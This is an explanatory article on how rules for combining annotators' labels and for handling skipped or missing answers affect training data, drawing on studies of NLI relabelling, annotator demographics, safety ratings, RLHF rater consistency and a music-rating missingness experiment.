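# How combining annotators' labels and handling missing answers change what models learn

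## How annotators' answers become training labels

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples paired with answers, such as a photograph with the name of the animal in it, an online comment with a verdict on whether it is offensive, or two chatbot replies with a note of which is better. For many tasks, the answers come from annotators, people who judge items to produce data for training or testing a model. Projects often give each item to several annotators, because one may be careless or may judge an item differently from another. The training file, though, usually stores one answer per item. An aggregation rule is any rule that turns several annotators' answers into one label or score, and the gold label is the label that the dataset then treats as correct.

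Some answers are also missing, because annotators skip items, decline to judge them or tick "unsure". Whoever prepares the file has to leave these gaps out or fill them in. Combining answers and handling gaps both happen before training starts, and both can discard information. Little is lost when every annotator answered and they all agreed. The loss mainly affects contested items, on which annotators gave different answers, and judgments that only a minority holds.

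### Five annotators and four comments

Suppose five annotators rate four comments for a content filter. They can give each comment a 0 (acceptable), 1 (borderline) or 2 (offensive), or skip it.

| | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Comment 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Comment 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | skip | skip |
| Comment 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

This grid holds the annotator-level labels, which record who gave which answer to which comment. The training file made from it depends on the rule used to combine those labels and handle missing answers.

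| Rule | Comment 1 | Comment 2 | Comment 3 | Comment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | offensive | acceptable | offensive | tie |
| Averaging | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.33 | 1.0 |
| Majority vote, expert decides ties | offensive | acceptable | offensive | offensive (expert's choice) |
| Soft labels (acceptable / borderline / offensive) | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0.6 / 0 / 0.4 | 0.33 / 0 / 0.67 | 0.4 / 0.2 / 0.4 |
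| Dropping items without a majority | offensive | acceptable | offensive | no row |

Majority vote keeps the answer that most annotators gave. On comment 3, two of the three answers decide the label, although five people saw the comment. If a script mistakenly reads the two blanks as zeros, the label changes to "acceptable" by three votes to two. Comment 4 is tied, so the programmer needs a tie-break, perhaps a coin toss or whichever label comes first in the list.

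Averaging is common for graded scales (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024, *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*), while majority vote is the usual choice for yes-or-no labels. Here, annotators split into two opposing camps on comments 2, 3 and 4, and only one of their thirteen answers was "borderline". Yet the average for each comment is closest to "borderline", which makes their disagreement look like a consensus on a middle view.

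Expert adjudication sends difficult items to a further judge. In *ReportLogic* (2026), a dataset of paired research reports, three annotators compared each pair, and a researcher with a doctorate re-examined the items on which all three differed or their split suggested real ambiguity. The researcher read both reports and the annotators' reasons before choosing one answer. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), an audit of how language-processing papers describe their annotators, used a milder version in which two people coded each task and discussed their differences, and a third settled any that remained. An adjudicator works from more than a vote count, which helps when the dissent comes from a misreading. But each item still ends up with one label, and on matters of taste the expert's opinion replaces the annotators' opinions.

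Dropping items without a majority removes comment 4, where opinion was most divided. A stricter project that wanted three matching answers out of five would lose comment 3 too. If the same rule governs the test data, nobody finds out how the finished model behaves on such comments. (Some other rules weight annotators by their estimated reliability, the classic example being the Dawid–Skene method of 1979.)

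### Hard labels and soft labels

A hard label puts all the weight on one class, while a soft label weights each class by the share of annotators who chose it. This choice affects the loss calculated during training.

A classifier assigns each class k a probability p_k, and training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, most often the cross-entropy

L = −Σ q_k log p_k,

where q_k is the weight that the training file puts on class k. With the hard label "acceptable", comment 2 has the target (1, 0, 0), and the loss shrinks to −log p for that one class. It reaches zero only when the model is certain. The unanimous comment 1 has the target (0, 0, 1), which demands certainty in just the same way. Nothing in either row records that one verdict was five to nil and the other three to two, so the classifier has no means of telling them apart by their labels.

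If one model gives comment 2 a probability of 0.6 for "acceptable" and 0.4 for "offensive", matching the five annotators, and another gives 0.99 and 0.01, their losses under the hard label are 0.51 and 0.01, so training favours the second model. Under the soft label (0.6, 0, 0.4), their losses are 0.67 and about 1.85, so training favours the first. A model trained on hard labels may still produce an uncertain prediction for comment 2, but that uncertainty comes from similar comments in the file with the opposite label.

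Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, a study of how Americans rate political images, describes moving away from majority voting as a one-line change that existing software supports. The study attributes the dominance of majority voting to annotation platforms built around a single label, which suggests that the default is largely inherited convention.

Soft labels lose information as well. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, construct three cases in which three annotators mark the emotions in a passage and may pick more than one:

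- One annotator marks fear and anticipation, another marks fear, and the last chooses "no emotion".
- Two annotators mark fear and the other marks anticipation.
- One annotator marks fear and anticipation, another marks fear, and the last leaves the field blank.

If a blank counts as a "no", fear gets two thirds of the votes and anticipation gets one third in every case. If the blank is left out of the count, fear's share in the last case rises to 1 and anticipation's rises to one half. Vote shares therefore depend on an earlier decision about missing answers, and a reader can't tell from the shares alone which decision was made.

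### The ways an answer can be absent

Many cells in a real grid of annotators and items are empty because the annotator was never asked about that item. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of rated chatbot answers for training reward models, which score how good an answer is and then help to train a language model. About 1,000 annotators worked on the dataset, and few of them ever rated the same items. Other cells are empty because of how the questionnaire is designed. In *IMPACTeen* (2026), a dataset on persuasion and manipulation in teenagers' communication, the follow-up fields are intentionally left empty when an annotator finds no social influence in the text.

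With a skip, by contrast, the annotator had the item and gave no answer. Sometimes the instructions require this. Wang and colleagues, for example, told annotators to skip any sample containing personal details such as names or phone numbers. Sometimes there is no stated reason. Öhman and colleagues studied three research assistants who labelled 1,677 sentence-length pieces of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, and one of them named an emotion for only 184. The form had a separate "no emotion" option, so the blanks cannot simply mean that the annotator felt no emotion when reading those passages.

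Most training files cannot record "unsure" as an answer. GoEmotions, a large emotion dataset that Öhman and colleagues re-analysed, let annotators mark an example as very unclear, and they did so in 3,411 of its 211,225 annotation rows. Among annotators with at least a hundred rows, use of the option ranged from none to about 12.6 per cent of rows. *IMPACTeen* has a comparable "hard to assess" option and counts it separately from other missing answers.

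Annotators may also refuse to give a judgment or a piece of information. Refusal is easiest to see when projects ask annotators about themselves. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of how annotators' characteristics relate to their answers, removed every "Prefer not to answer" along with the blanks because they complicated the statistical models, though it acknowledged that such replies may be informative.

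Skips, refusals and "unsure" are all forms of non-response, where an annotator is asked for a judgment and gives no usable answer. Gaps can also arise in two ways after annotators finish. Answers can tie, which is why comment 4 has five answers but no label. Projects also discard answers during quality control, either individually or by removing every answer from an annotator they do not trust. Wang and colleagues excluded roughly half of the annotations they collected in this way.

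### Missing at random, and otherwise

Whether a missing answer does harm depends on why it is missing. Statisticians classify the reasons by what the chance of a missing answer depends on. Here, M is the event that an answer is missing, Y is the answer itself, and O is everything on record, such as the comment's length or the annotator's other ratings.

Answers are missing completely at random (MCAR) when the chance that an answer is missing doesn't depend on the item, the annotator or the answer itself, so P(M | O, Y) = P(M). For example, a server fault might delete one answer in twenty at random. This leaves fewer answers, but they are still typical of the full set.

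Answers are, confusingly, called "missing at random" (MAR) when the chance that an answer is missing (M) may depend on the observed record (O) but, given that record, does not depend on the missing answer (Y): P(M | O, Y) = P(M | O). Suppose annotators skip long comments more often than short ones. If those who skip would have answered like those who reply to comments of the same length, the answers are MAR given length, and an analyst can adjust for it.

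Answers are missing not at random (MNAR) when the probability that an answer is missing depends on the answer itself, even after accounting for the recorded data. For example, annotators who find a comment vile may close the window instead of rating it, so "offensive" answers would go missing more often than "acceptable" ones, even among comments that look alike in the data.

Comment 3 shows why this is awkward in practice. If Dan and Eve skipped it out of disgust and would both have called it offensive, the full count would be four to one for "offensive". If they both thought it harmless and not worth a click, "acceptable" would win three to two. The grid looks the same in both cases. *Who and What?* points out that it is rarely clear which of the three mechanisms produced a missing answer.

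Sometimes the data can rule out, or nearly rule out, one of these mechanisms. On the 184 Hemingway passages that the sparse annotator labeled, the other two annotators had an overlap score of 0.49, compared with 0.38 on the whole text (1 means identical labels). This is hard to reconcile with MCAR, because the sparse annotator seems to have been more likely to skip passages on which the other two disagreed. The difference doesn't distinguish MAR from MNAR, and Öhman and colleagues decline to treat the higher score as a corrected measure of agreement.

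Quality control can itself create the worst kind of missing data. When a project deletes answers because they differ from the rest, the chance of deletion depends on the answer. For anyone who receives only the cleaned file, the data are therefore missing not at random.

### Kappa, and how to raise it

Projects usually judge the quality of their labels by how far annotators agree. Raw agreement flatters them. Two annotators who each call 95 per cent of comments acceptable would match on about 90 per cent of comments even if they answered at random in those proportions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

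κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. If those two annotators match on 95 per cent of comments, kappa is only about 0.47. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to such measures, lists Fleiss' kappa for larger groups and Krippendorff's alpha for data with missing answers.

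A high kappa shows that the remaining annotators are consistent. James stresses that it does not show they are right, since biased or oversimplified guidelines can also produce it. It also does not show that the original annotators agreed. In the invented grid, Fleiss' kappa over comments 1, 2 and 4, which everyone answered, is 0.11. Removing Dan and Eve as unreliable raises it to 0.61 and makes comment 2, originally split three to two, unanimous. Dropping comment 4 for lack of consensus then raises kappa to 1, although nobody has changed an answer.

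*HelpSteer2* raised its annotators' agreement on helpfulness partly by discarding ratings. Its weighted kappa, which penalises wide gaps between ratings more than narrow ones, started at 0.465. The project clarified its guidelines on difficult cases, kept only the three most similar ratings where there were up to five, and removed annotators who seemed untrustworthy or often disagreed with others. Kappa rose to 0.706. Clearer guidelines may well account for a good part of that rise, but the published figures do not separate their effect from that of removing ratings and annotators. Kappa then rose to 0.791 solely because the project dropped the samples on which helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points, about a tenth of the total. Wang and colleagues chose that threshold as a compromise, because they recognised that some of the spread came from personal preference rather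 than misunderstanding.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three filters for removing spammers, one of them based on average kappa, and found that they often removed honest annotators who disagreed. The tests used two datasets with known spammers: safety ratings from 123 annotators, 19 of them spammers, and a survey of 207 crowdworkers, 40 of them spammers. Most spammers gave answers that looked like everybody else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer, which can agree quite well with a majority. On the safety ratings, the kappa filter helped slightly as long as it removed no more than about 4 per cent of annotators. Past 5 per cent, every method moved the average label away from that of the honest annotators. Two datasets are limited evidence, but no others among the 22 considered were both suitable and still available.

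### Error or difference of judgment

Whether the loss of Dan's and Eve's answers is a repair or a distortion depends on what disagreement is. One view holds that each item has a true answer and that disagreement is mostly error around it. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write this as a model borrowed from survey research:

Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt.

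The answer that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t depends on the item's true label μ_j, its difficulty β_j, the annotator's consistent biases ρ_i and a temporary lapse σ_ijt, such as tiredness. Aggregating answers makes sense because, with enough annotators, the lapses should tend to cancel out.

The other view goes by the name of perspectivism. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, argued for building the differing opinions of annotators into machine learning instead of voting them away. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objected to the habit of treating such variation as noise when an item may have several plausible answers. In the notation of Chew and colleagues, the single truth μ_j gives way to

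μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij,

where δ_ij is annotator i's own stable reading of item j. The error terms stay, so a perspectivist can grant that people misread things. The dispute is over the size of δ. On comment 2, either Dan and Eve slipped, or they understood the comment perfectly well and think it offensive.

More context would settle some disagreements between annotators but not others. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. The first is a threat whose target might be a person or a dog, and knowing which the speaker meant would settle the disagreement. The second is the sentence "I hate boomers", which is already clear, but readers still differ on whether it counts as hate speech.

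A more direct check is to ask the same people again, since errors should often disappear on a second look and considered judgments should mostly survive. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of methods for modelling disagreement (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), cites a finding that annotators contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. Chew and colleagues analysed a dataset in which four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, explained their answers, and reviewed them two months later. Compared with other items, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error when error meant departing from the consensus, but about a third lower odds when it meant rejecting one's own earlier answer and explanation. Four annotators is a small sample, and the analysis identified ambiguous items partly from the pattern of answers, which inflates the first figure.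 Even so, these annotators tended to stand by their answers on the items where they most often broke with the consensus.

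## Studies of whose judgments are outvoted

The four annotators who reviewed their own answers after two months were working on natural language inference. In this task, an annotator takes one sentence as true and decides whether a second sentence follows from it (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The task looks factual and seems to leave little room for personal values, so it is where one would most expect disagreement to be mere noise. Researchers have also kept unusually good records of how annotators answered.

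### Pairs without a gold label

Much of the research on this task relies on two English datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI. For MultiNLI, described in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017), an annotator read a sentence and wrote three more, one for each label. For the development and test sets, four other annotators then labelled each pair, and a gold label needed three of the five votes. With three possible labels, a pair has no gold label only when the votes split two, two and one, which happened to 1.8 per cent of the validated pairs in MultiNLI and 2.0 per cent in SNLI. These pairs remain in the MultiNLI files with a dash instead of a gold label, and Williams and colleagues tell users to leave them out of standard evaluations.

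The dash covers only about 1,140 SNLI pairs and 720 MultiNLI pairs, going by the totals in *OCNLI* (Hu, Richardson and colleagues, 2020), which introduces a Chinese dataset built in the same way. The Chinese annotators failed to reach a majority slightly less often, on 1.2 to 1.7 per cent of pairs.

Far more disagreement is lost from pairs that did get a gold label. All five annotators agreed on only 58 per cent of pairs in each English dataset, so about four pairs in ten have a gold label that at least one annotator disagreed with. MultiNLI's 393,000 training pairs have only one label each, from the person who wrote the second sentence, so the file doesn't show which pairs are contested.

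### A hundred labels per item

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, tested whether such narrow majorities persist when more people label the same items. They collected 100 new labels for each of 1,514 SNLI and 1,599 MultiNLI development pairs on which exactly three of the five original annotators had agreed. They did the same for all 1,532 development items of αNLI, a related dataset in which annotators choose the likelier of two explanations for an outcome. The resulting dataset, ChaosNLI, contains 464,500 labels.

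The researchers could not screen annotators by agreement because they wanted to measure disagreement. Instead, they found items on which more than 95 per cent of 50 annotators gave the same answer and used those as checks. Applicants had to answer five easy check items correctly before they could start. Later checks made up about a tenth of the work, and annotators who scored below 75 per cent on them could not continue. For the SNLI and MultiNLI pairs, about 40 per cent of applicants failed the entry test. This screening catches carelessness without penalising anyone for an unusual answer to a contested item.

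The new majority differed from the old label on 25 per cent of the SNLI pairs, 32 per cent of the MultiNLI pairs and 11 per cent of the αNLI items, which originally had one label each. The SNLI and MultiNLI figures cover only the pairs with the closest votes. The project did not relabel the other pairs, so the changes affect at least 3.8 per cent of the full SNLI development set and at least 5.1 per cent of the MultiNLI set. In a pilot with 100 SNLI pairs on which the original five annotators had all agreed, 50 new annotators still disagreed somewhat, though much less than on the close votes.

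This many labels could change even if the original annotators were careful, because a narrow vote among five people is weak evidence of what most people think. Suppose 60 per cent of a population would choose one label and 40 per cent another. If five people drawn at random from it split three to two, there is a 40 per cent chance that the three hold the less common view. If the population is split 75 to 25, the chance is 25 per cent.

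Extra labels reversed the majority on one SNLI pair and produced a tie on another. In the first pair, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the second sentence claims that she is listening to music. The original annotators chose entailment by three to two, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral, so the two discarded answers matched the view of the large majority. In the other pair, a person glides under a huge parachute, and the second sentence has them "falling to safety". The original vote was again three to two for entailment, but the new annotators split 50–50 between entailment and neutral.

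Even a large majority does not guarantee that an answer is correct. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) examined 450 of the relabelled MultiNLI pairs and 60 of those marked with a dash, and identified ten sources of disagreement. In one pair, the first sentence gives the share of a hospital chain's beds that are empty. The second repeats the figure but adds "said the report", although the first mentions no report. Three of the original five annotators and 97 of the later 100 chose entailment. On a strict reading, the few who chose neutral are right, because the source of the figure is new information.

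Other disagreements came from the sentences or the instructions. In one item, a speaker says a venue isn't large enough, after people "squeezed" about 40,000 into it. Three annotators judged that this implies the place doesn't hold many people, and two judged that it contradicts that claim. Both answers are reasonable, since "many" has no fixed meaning for a stadium. Other items pair two questions, and the guidelines never define what it would mean for one question to contradict another. Jiang and de Marneffe conclude that a 60–40 split can mean different things on different items.

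### Asking annotators why they differ

Researchers can also ask annotators about their disagreements, as was done for VariErr, the four-annotator dataset that Chew and colleagues analysed. According to *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026), VariErr uses about 500 items from ChaosNLI, and its annotators reviewed one another's explanations as well as their own. Chew and colleagues found evidence that difficult items, lasting differences between annotators and momentary lapses all contributed to the disagreement, so neither "noise" nor "opinion" describes all of it.

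*ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on the reasoning behind toxic comments, had annotators review their disagreements with the other annotators' answers in view. Before this review, they had given identical answers on 34 to 82 per cent of comments, depending on the question. Some differences turned out to be mistakes, which they corrected. In other cases they decided that both answers were correct. Counting these as agreement raised the figure to at least 72 per cent on every question. Most remaining disagreements were subjective, usually because annotators read a comment differently but accepted the other reading as valid.

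Much of the apparent disagreement in *ToxiREX* therefore did not come from differing views, so a minority label does not always reflect a minority opinion. But plain error doesn't explain the rest of the disagreement. Hate-speech annotations also suggest that annotators disagree for reasons other than error. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), 73 per cent of annotator pairs who chose different labels for borderline posts had highlighted substantially overlapping words as their evidence.

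### Whose answers match the majority

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) tested whether annotators disagreed with the majority about equally often in eight yes-or-no tasks covering hate speech, sentiment and six emotions. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, they calculated Cohen's kappa between each annotator's labels and the majority labels on the same items.

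Agreement with the majority varied widely. For disgust, 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3, and for sentiment, about a third of the 1,481 annotators had very low agreement. Some of this spread comes from how agreement was measured. The sentiment annotators labelled only about 40 items each, so their individual scores are imprecise. Kappa also tends to be low for rare labels, and any one of the 28 emotions is likely to be rare. However, each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority label, which makes agreement look higher than it would against an independent panel.

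Prabhakaran and colleagues then compared demographic groups of annotators in the sentiment data, the only data with suitable demographic information. They left out groups with fewer than 50 members and ran separate one-way analyses of variance for race, gender and political affiliation, which test whether group averages differ by more than chance would explain.

| Group | Average kappa with the majority label | Result of the test |
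|---|---|---|
| White annotators | 0.42 | Significant difference by race (p = 0.02); White and Black annotators differ (p = 0.03) |
| Black annotators | 0.37 | |
| Moderates | 0.42 | No significant difference by politics |
| Conservatives | 0.40 | |
| Liberals | 0.38 | |

Male and female annotators did not differ significantly either. The gap between White and Black annotators was a modest 0.05, compared with a standard deviation of about 0.26 within each group. Many Black annotators therefore agreed with the majority more than the typical White annotator did. The result for race would also narrowly miss significance after a standard correction for running three tests. The reported degrees of freedom imply about 2,390 observations, but the dataset has only 1,481 annotators. If the analysis counted some people more than once, the true p-value would be higher. The study is good evidence that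 majority labels match some annotators' judgments much better than others', but rather weak evidence that race explains the difference.

### Rules behind safety ratings

A low kappa shows that an annotator is often outvoted, but not on what kinds of text. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) addressed this by fitting a small, readable model to each annotator's ratings. Their method lists the concepts present in each text, such as mentions of weapons or a chatbot changing the subject, then searches for combinations of concepts that predict when the annotator answers "unsafe". These combinations become rules, such as "false factual claims, and the chatbot is kind, and the chatbot changes the subject". The model treats a text as safe unless it triggers a rule.

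To test the method, Oesterling and colleagues told one AI annotator to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted rules recovered the difference. For ordinary AI annotators, the simple models matched 71 to 83 per cent of held-out labels. They then used DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations between a chatbot and a user trying to provoke it. The raters were meant to judge only the chatbot's reply.

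Some of the disagreement in DICES came from raters who misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe because the user had been offensive, even when the chatbot answered harmlessly. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging the user, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. Experts labeled those replies safe, but Oesterling and colleagues consider the policy unclear on both points. Better instructions would address the misunderstanding, but the other two cases need a decision about what "safe" should cover.

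They also fitted rules to the majority answer within each demographic group and compared them with rules fitted to the overall majority. Most groups had rules that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe and the overall majority considered safe. Millennials were more likely than older raters to object when a user insisted that the Earth is flat and the chatbot responded warmly before moving on to Mount Everest. College-educated raters objected to a suggestion of tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice, while those with less education did not. The distinctive rules explained less of the dissent among women, White raters, Generation Z and the college-educated. Each of these was the largest group in its category, so the overall majority answer already reflected many of its views.

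These results identify particular judgments that a majority vote would erase, which Prabhakaran's averages could not do. Their main weakness is that the rules can label a text unsafe but never safe, so the method cannot describe a group that finds the majority too strict. Taking a majority within each group also hides disagreement among its members. Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that demographic identity causes the differences. With 350 conversations, a rule may be based on only a few examples.

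### When the targeted group disagrees

If a comment insults a small group, most of the people rating it will probably belong to other groups, and a majority vote gives no extra weight to the answers of those who belong to the targeted group. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue that members of the targeted group are usually well placed to judge the harm, because they would suffer it and have the most relevant experience.

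The system has two parts, both built on language models that were modest for 2023. The first predicts which group a comment targets. The second predicts how a particular annotator would rate the comment, from 0 (not offensive) to 4 (very offensive), using the text, the annotator's demographics and a short survey about their online experiences. Together they estimate how annotators from the targeted group would rate the comment, so a moderator could review comments where this estimate differs from the majority's judgment.

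The baseline used only the text and was trained on the average rating. Its predictions of the targeted group's average rating were off by 0.76 points, compared with 0.59 for the fuller system. For ratings by individual members of the group, the error fell from 0.89 to 0.73. The fuller system also predicted which groups each comment targeted. In a hand-checked sample of 100 comments, these predictions were exactly right for 58 per cent and at least partly right for 81 per cent.

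Information about annotators evidently helps to predict their ratings. It is less clear that the baseline was less accurate for targeted groups than for other annotators. Its error on individual ratings was 0.88 for all annotators and 0.89 for members of the targeted group. Its error on the average rating was much larger for the targeted group (0.76 against 0.49), but an average over one or two people is harder to predict than an average over five. Fleisig and colleagues measure prediction error, not how often the targeted group is outvoted. They warn that using predicted opinions can mean treating a group as if all its members thought alike, and that it is no substitute for recruiting more of them.

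The most informative single item about an annotator was whether they thought toxic posts were a problem, with race second. More recent evidence from the same dataset also favours attitudes over demographics. *Who and What?* analysed it alongside three other datasets of harmful language, using statistical models that account for differences in how harsh annotators are and how bad the texts are. The only annotator characteristics that predicted ratings in each of three separate samples were attitudes to the specific comment, namely whether the annotator was fine with seeing it and whether they thought it should be removed. Those questions nearly repeat the rating question, so the result does little to explain where the judgment comes from.

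In two of the other datasets, no annotator characteristic had a reliable effect by itself, but combinations sometimes did. Older annotators gave higher hate-speech ratings than younger ones if they were liberal and lower ratings if they were conservative, so the two patterns could cancel out in a simple comparison by age. In another dataset, women tended to give higher ratings to texts with slurs about prostitution. But when the researchers split that dataset's annotators into two similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both. The method deliberately suppresses small or uncertain effects, so a missing effect does not prove that groups agree. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that an annotator's race, age or gender reveals how they will vote.

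### Answers that may not be opinions

The case so far for keeping minority answers assumes that annotators had a view to record. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings or comparisons of a chatbot's answers to help train it. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Keeping a dissenting answer that began that way does not protect anyone's point of view.

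Their most direct evidence comes from people who rated the same thing more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, one annotator rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of identical content differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference, because the content gave little reason to have one, and that 14 reflected a preference formed on the spot. (These are shares of cases already known to be inconsistent, not of all ratings.)

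PluriHarms had 100 people rate how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, and compared the ratings they gave to requests with the same meaning but different wording. Ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of comparisons and by no more than 15 points in 70.8 per cent. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rephrased version. The comparisons rest on only three pairs of requests, and one researcher judged the requests in each pair to be equivalent. Even so, a change from 100 to 0 seems unlikely to reflect a considered minority view.

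The finding with the most direct bearing on majority labels is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. That filter didn't use repeated or reworded items. It used an inconsistency ratio, calculated as follows:

1. Three language models sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the analysis keeps only the themes on which all three agree.
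2. For each annotator with at least five prompts in a theme, the variance of their ratings in that theme measures how widely the ratings spread.
3. Repeated random draws of the same number of prompts from everything that annotator rated give an expected variance.
4. The ratio is the variance in the theme divided by the expected variance.

A ratio well below 1 means that the annotator gives more similar ratings to prompts on one theme than to prompts in general. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

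But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. An annotator might rate five drug-related prompts 10, 20, 50, 80 and 95, in order of danger, and give the same ratings a month later. If their ratings vary as widely on other themes, the ratio will be close to 1. An annotator who gives 90 to every prompt that mentions drugs will have a ratio of 0 on that theme, provided their other ratings vary. The measure can therefore favour annotators who apply a blanket rule over those who draw careful distinctions.

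The filter also favours annotators who see more harm. Annotators with ratios below the median rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than those above it, and the correlation between an annotator's ratio and average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable answers bias the data towards leniency. Lenient annotators could also have a wider spread because they object to the worst requests on a theme but not the mild ones. If so, the filter removed a real opinion and left data that are missing not at random. The published analysis does not distinguish between the two explanations.

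The flips came from a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took their majority verdict, counting ratings above 50 as harmful. Compared with draws from all annotators, 17 prompts changed verdict when the draws came only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. The paper does not show how these counts produce 18.6 per cent. The total would be about 91 prompts if the percentage covers only the 17, or about 150 if it covers all 28. In the second case, the percentage would include flips caused by keeping only the less consistent annotators. The paper also does not compare these results with draws from a randomly chosen half, which would show how many verdicts change just because the pool is different.

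Race, gender, politics, education and several psychological measures barely predicted the ratio among 97 PluriHarms annotators, so this filter probably would not have removed a recognisable demographic group. It could still remove people from every group who share a minority opinion. The ratio varied much more between themes than between annotators (a variance of 0.036 against 0.008), which suggests that the subject matters more than the person, so removing annotators is a blunt response.

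Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that strict filters can discard valid answers, and they leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. They also recommend showing some items to the same annotator again, which is a fairer test because someone with an unusual but consistent view would pass it. However, the DICES raters who consistently judged the user instead of the chatbot would also pass, because repetition cannot detect a consistent misunderstanding.

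### From votes to trained models

Of these studies, only *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* compares models trained on majority labels, on soft labels and on each annotator's labels separately. The others do not establish how the rule for combining labels affects a model. Nie and colleagues relabelled development items, so their corrections affect how researchers score a model, not what it learned. The rules in Oesterling and colleagues describe annotators, not how a chatbot or content filter would behave after training on their labels. Fleisig and colleagues come closest, but their fuller system both learns from individual ratings instead of averages and receives information about who the annotators are, so its improvement over the baseline could come from either change.

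A trained model may also give an outvoted answer, such as Dan and Eve's, if they win the vote on similar comments. If they lose every time, the model has no labels from which to learn their view. A table of votes does not show how often each of these happens, and it also leaves out anyone who skipped the item.

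## Studies of who does not answer, and on which items

You can't tell from an annotation file how the people who skipped an item would have answered, as with comment 3 in the invented grid. The clearest test of whether missing answers are random comes from a music service rather than an annotation project. Its listeners rated some songs and left most unrated.

### Songs that listeners chose to rate

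LaunchCast was a Yahoo! music streaming service. Listeners could give the current song one to five stars, and their ratings influenced what the service played them next. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2007) tested whether the missing ratings were missing at random, as most methods for predicting ratings assumed.

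In August and September 2006, 35,786 listeners joined the study through a link in the player. Most of the analysis covers the 5,400 who already had at least ten ratings on record. Each participant filled in a questionnaire and then rated ten songs drawn at random from a fixed set of 1,000. Participants could play a 30-second clip before rating. The researchers compared these ratings with those the same people had given to songs from the set during normal listening.

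Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the random songs. The difference came mainly from which songs people had rated, rather than from harsher rating in the study. In about 1,700 cases a participant had rated the same song both times, and the two ratings agreed well.

The random songs matter because the database alone fits more than one explanation. If half of its ratings are five stars, listeners may love half of all music, or they may love very little and rate mostly what they love. When the researchers pick the songs and participants rate all of them, a listener's opinion has no influence on whether a rating exists. The random ratings therefore show roughly what the complete data would look like, and make it possible to estimate

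μ_v = P(rated, and worth v stars) / P(worth v stars),

the chance that a listener has rated a song they would give v stars. The top of the fraction comes from the ordinary database and the bottom from the random songs. Using 400 participants, Marlin and colleagues estimated this chance at 1.4, 1.1, 2.7, 6.3 and 22.5 per cent for one to five stars. A five-star song was thus about 16 times as likely to have a rating as a one-star song.

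In the questionnaire, 64.85 per cent of participants said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. They also estimated how often they rated the songs they heard:

| Opinion of the song | Rate it very often | Rate it often | Rate it infrequently, very infrequently or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 77.6% | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| Don't like | 64.2% | 22.5% | 13.3% |
| Neutral | 36.5% | 26.8% | 36.7% |
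| Like | 72.6% | 25.3% | 2.1% |
| Love | 93.9% | 5.5% | 0.6% |

Listeners said they were more likely to rate songs they hated than songs they felt neutral about. But the estimated chance of a rating was lower for one-star songs than for three-star songs, most likely because the service had learned their tastes and seldom played songs they hated. If so, some of the missing low ratings are for songs the listener never heard, which is not strictly non-response.

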